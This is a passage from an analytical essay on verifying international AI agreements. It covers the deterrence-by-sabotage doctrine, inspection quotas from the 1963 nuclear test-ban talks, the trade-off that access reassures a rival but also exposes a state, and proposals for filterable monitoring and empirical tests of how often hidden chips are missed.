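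*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to Arnold and other critics of the sabotage doctrine, which Hendrycks proposed with two others. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without the doctrine. They think states will need a strong reason to accept verification, and that the threat of sabotage supplies one. They also point out that in most projections, automated AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react.

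This is a fair defence of the doctrine, but it doesn't show that a rival can observe progress accurately, which is what an innocent state needs. The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend may prevent a war over a mistake, but it may also make small attacks on innocent programs more common. Mild sabotage, at the bottom of the ladder, has a low S, so a rival can find it worthwhile at a much lower level of doubt than a missile strike would require.

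They do help the prover in one respect. They agree that a threat to attack at a vague point such as "AGI" would not work, and they offer a more specific threshold, a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. A state could deny having such a fleet much more concretely than it could deny being close to AGI.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, accepts that some doubt will remain: "We will not prove the negative." He wants monitoring that detects consequential cheating early enough for the other side to respond. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both could go on developing AI without being taken by surprise.

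Early warning gives a nervous government a reason to wait. Let w be the chance that, if the capability exists, a warning will come while sabotage would still work as well as it would today. Attacking now is then better than waiting only if the warning would come too late, which has probability 1 − w if the capability exists.

Attacking now pays if p × q × L × (1 − w) > S

This leaves out the losses from the later attack, which make little difference when p is small. For the government with a threshold of 1%, an 80% chance of timely warning raises the threshold to 5%, so it can accept a doubt of 4%. It could accept that doubt as long as the chance of warning was at least 75%. Better warning can therefore help the prover as much as a large reduction in suspicion.

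The warning has to come before the model is finished because, as Daley points out, detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase gradually, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. His scheme would give little warning of a stolen model, because the thief has no large training run to declare.

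Daley also admits that his bargain depends on what each side expects from the race. If a large lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no reason to warn its rival. A state well behind would probably welcome the agreement, but the leader might refuse it.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They think states could learn to verify datacentre computing within a few years, even on the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small datacentres at little cost and that algorithms may improve rapidly.

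Checking that a state follows the rules in its datacentres only partly shows that it lacks near-AGI capability, since it could still have a hidden cluster or a stolen model. Harack and his co-authors do not promise certainty. They quote George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who testified about a 1987 missile treaty that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but judged that its layers of checks would be enough. Their main disagreement with Daley is over whether a state can let a hostile power monitor its computing without giving away its secrets. They expect the technology to make this possible in most cases, while Daley regards it as unproven against a determined state.

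### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

The number of inspections the United States sought had already fallen. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the usual number in Washington had been 20, or a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

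The original quota implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. Suppose five of these were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting at least one secret test |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 7 | 31% |
| 20 | 68% |

Inspectors would do better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but even 20 inspections would leave some doubt. Seismologists could estimate these chances, but they could not say whether a 14% risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev or how much a few undetected tests would harm the United States.

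The American debate was also about whether to stop testing at all. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted some risk of Soviet cheating because he thought the country would be in more danger without a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only an energetic test program could give the United States nuclear superiority, an objection that no number of inspections would have resolved. They could have doomed a treaty by opposing it in the Senate. The treaty the two countries signed with Britain in August 1963 did not ban underground tests, the ones for which a ban had required inspections.

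Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. Daley concludes from her history that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards, but politicians choose among them. He gives the example of a state that muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real and both sides of the debate used genuine science, but opponents of a ban assumed that conditions would favour the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work.

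A harsher article with the same title, *The politics of verification* (1993), argues that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring, and that the main obstacle to further limits was several administrations' unwillingness to address the real question.

The standard can also change with the government. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, American policy in the 1970s required "adequate" verification, but the Reagan administration replaced this with a stricter test of "effective" verification, which emphasised on-site inspection. A state that satisfies one American president about its AI program might have to meet a different standard under the next.

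Harack et al. note that states spent decades on verification before they agreed to ban chemical weapons, but banned biological weapons with no verification system. This was partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously, which means they believed L in the formula was small. The Soviet Union's huge secret bioweapons program shows how badly a government can misjudge the risk it is accepting. For AI, leaders who expect a rival's AGI to bring dominance will demand much stronger evidence than leaders who expect a useful new technology, even if both receive the same inspection reports.

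### Access that reassures and exposes

The obvious way to reduce the remaining doubt is to ask for more access, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state with nothing to hide may rationally refuse. For an arms deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much about the monitored state's weaknesses that the other side would do better to break the deal and exploit them.

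Their model specifies how much transparency a deal requires. In each period, a state that cheats has some chance of completing its weapon and some chance of being detected first. Either outcome ends the deal, because the model assumes that the rival learns of a finished weapon immediately. Ignoring time discounting, the state will keep to the deal if the following condition holds.

Chance that cheating ends the deal × reward for complying ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying

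Suppose a state spends 2 units on a secret attempt to build a weapon, with a 10% chance of a success worth 100. Its expected gain from cheating is 8. If the most its rival can offer for compliance is worth 20, cheating must have at least a 40% chance of ending the deal to cancel that gain. A finished weapon would reveal the cheating, which accounts for 10 percentage points, so monitoring has to catch at least a third of the unfinished attempts. A finished AI system might stay secret, in which case monitoring would have to catch at least 40% of all attempts.

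The security requirement can be just as demanding, because access that lowers p, the rival's doubt, may raise q, the chance that sabotage succeeds. Suppose inspections reduce p from 8% to 4%, but also show the rival how the datacentres get their power and where their defences are weak, which raises q from 0.2 to 0.5. If L is 300 and S is 5, the expected loss that an attack would prevent rises from 4.8 to 6, which is more than S, so the attack becomes worthwhile. This applies only if a secret project would depend on the sites the inspectors saw, but the prover can't be sure whether its rival believes it would.

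Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

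Khrushchev's refusal to admit inspectors fits this account. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A state trying to show it is far from AGI wants inspectors to see that its AI program is weak, but like Khrushchev, it may want to hide weaknesses in its cyber defences or its army.

Coe and Vaynman disagree with historians such as Gallagher who treat domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that hawks can block a deal because the other side, fearing for its security, refuses the access that would satisfy them. The test-ban talks support both explanations, since Khrushchev feared spies and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing anyway. Better technology may let a state safely offer its rival more access, but that can't satisfy an opponent who wants the talks to fail.

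Harack et al. expect the trade-off to be workable for most of the AI agreements they studied. Its severity depends on how sensitive the exposed information is, how much of it is unrelated to the agreement, and how much the rival's spies already know. If American or Chinese intelligence can see as much as Hendrycks et al. believe, a state loses less by opening its declared datacentres. Harack et al. also describe hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips closely without revealing their exact location. This would suit a state that fears attack, although the verifier would still have to check for other chips.

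### Daley's loop and his two remedies

According to Daley, these difficulties make one another worse. When a state limits access because it fears espionage, its rival remains in doubt. The rival's politicians and officials use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

A single refusal can start this. If the prover in the earlier example refused the chip count, the other three checks would leave a doubt of about 8% instead of 4%. A rival with a 5% threshold would then ask for a replacement, which might be more intrusive than the count.

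Better AI monitoring tools can make a state offer its rival less, because software that helps a verifier detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Daley warns that a series of summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computers are. The rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the state has to allow for that when it decides what to hand over.

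One of Daley's remedies, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the answer to the agreed question from all other information and lets the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of the other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

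Filterability would help most at declared datacentres, where the verifier can ask narrow questions, such as whether a training run stayed under the limit. It would help much less with the search for undeclared ones, because inspectors who visit an army base to look for hidden chips have to see the base, and software cannot erase what they have seen. Daley also acknowledges that filterability cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining what they learn through the agreement with what they know from elsewhere.

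His other remedy is to test the doubts. Experts would agree beforehand on which methods of cheating to examine, disclose who paid for the work, repeat one another's experiments and publish the range of uncertainty. For sensitive methods, a panel that both sides trust would release only the conclusions, so that the details could not help a state cheat. An opponent who claimed that a state could hide a large cluster would then have to dispute a measured result.

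This seems the more useful remedy for a state claiming to lack a capability, because the miss probability is the weakest number in its case. However, a government that distrusts its rival may also distrust the panel's members. Tests also cannot establish how much risk is acceptable, so a determined opponent can always ask for a lower risk.

Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for that, so he proposes short rounds of testing that each country could begin separately. A government could, for example, hide small clusters of chips on its own territory and ask a team with access only to satellite images, power records and trade data to find them. If the team found 12 out of 20, the measured miss rate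 would be 40%. A state that had spent years hiding a real project would probably be harder to detect, so a verifier should treat that rate as a minimum.
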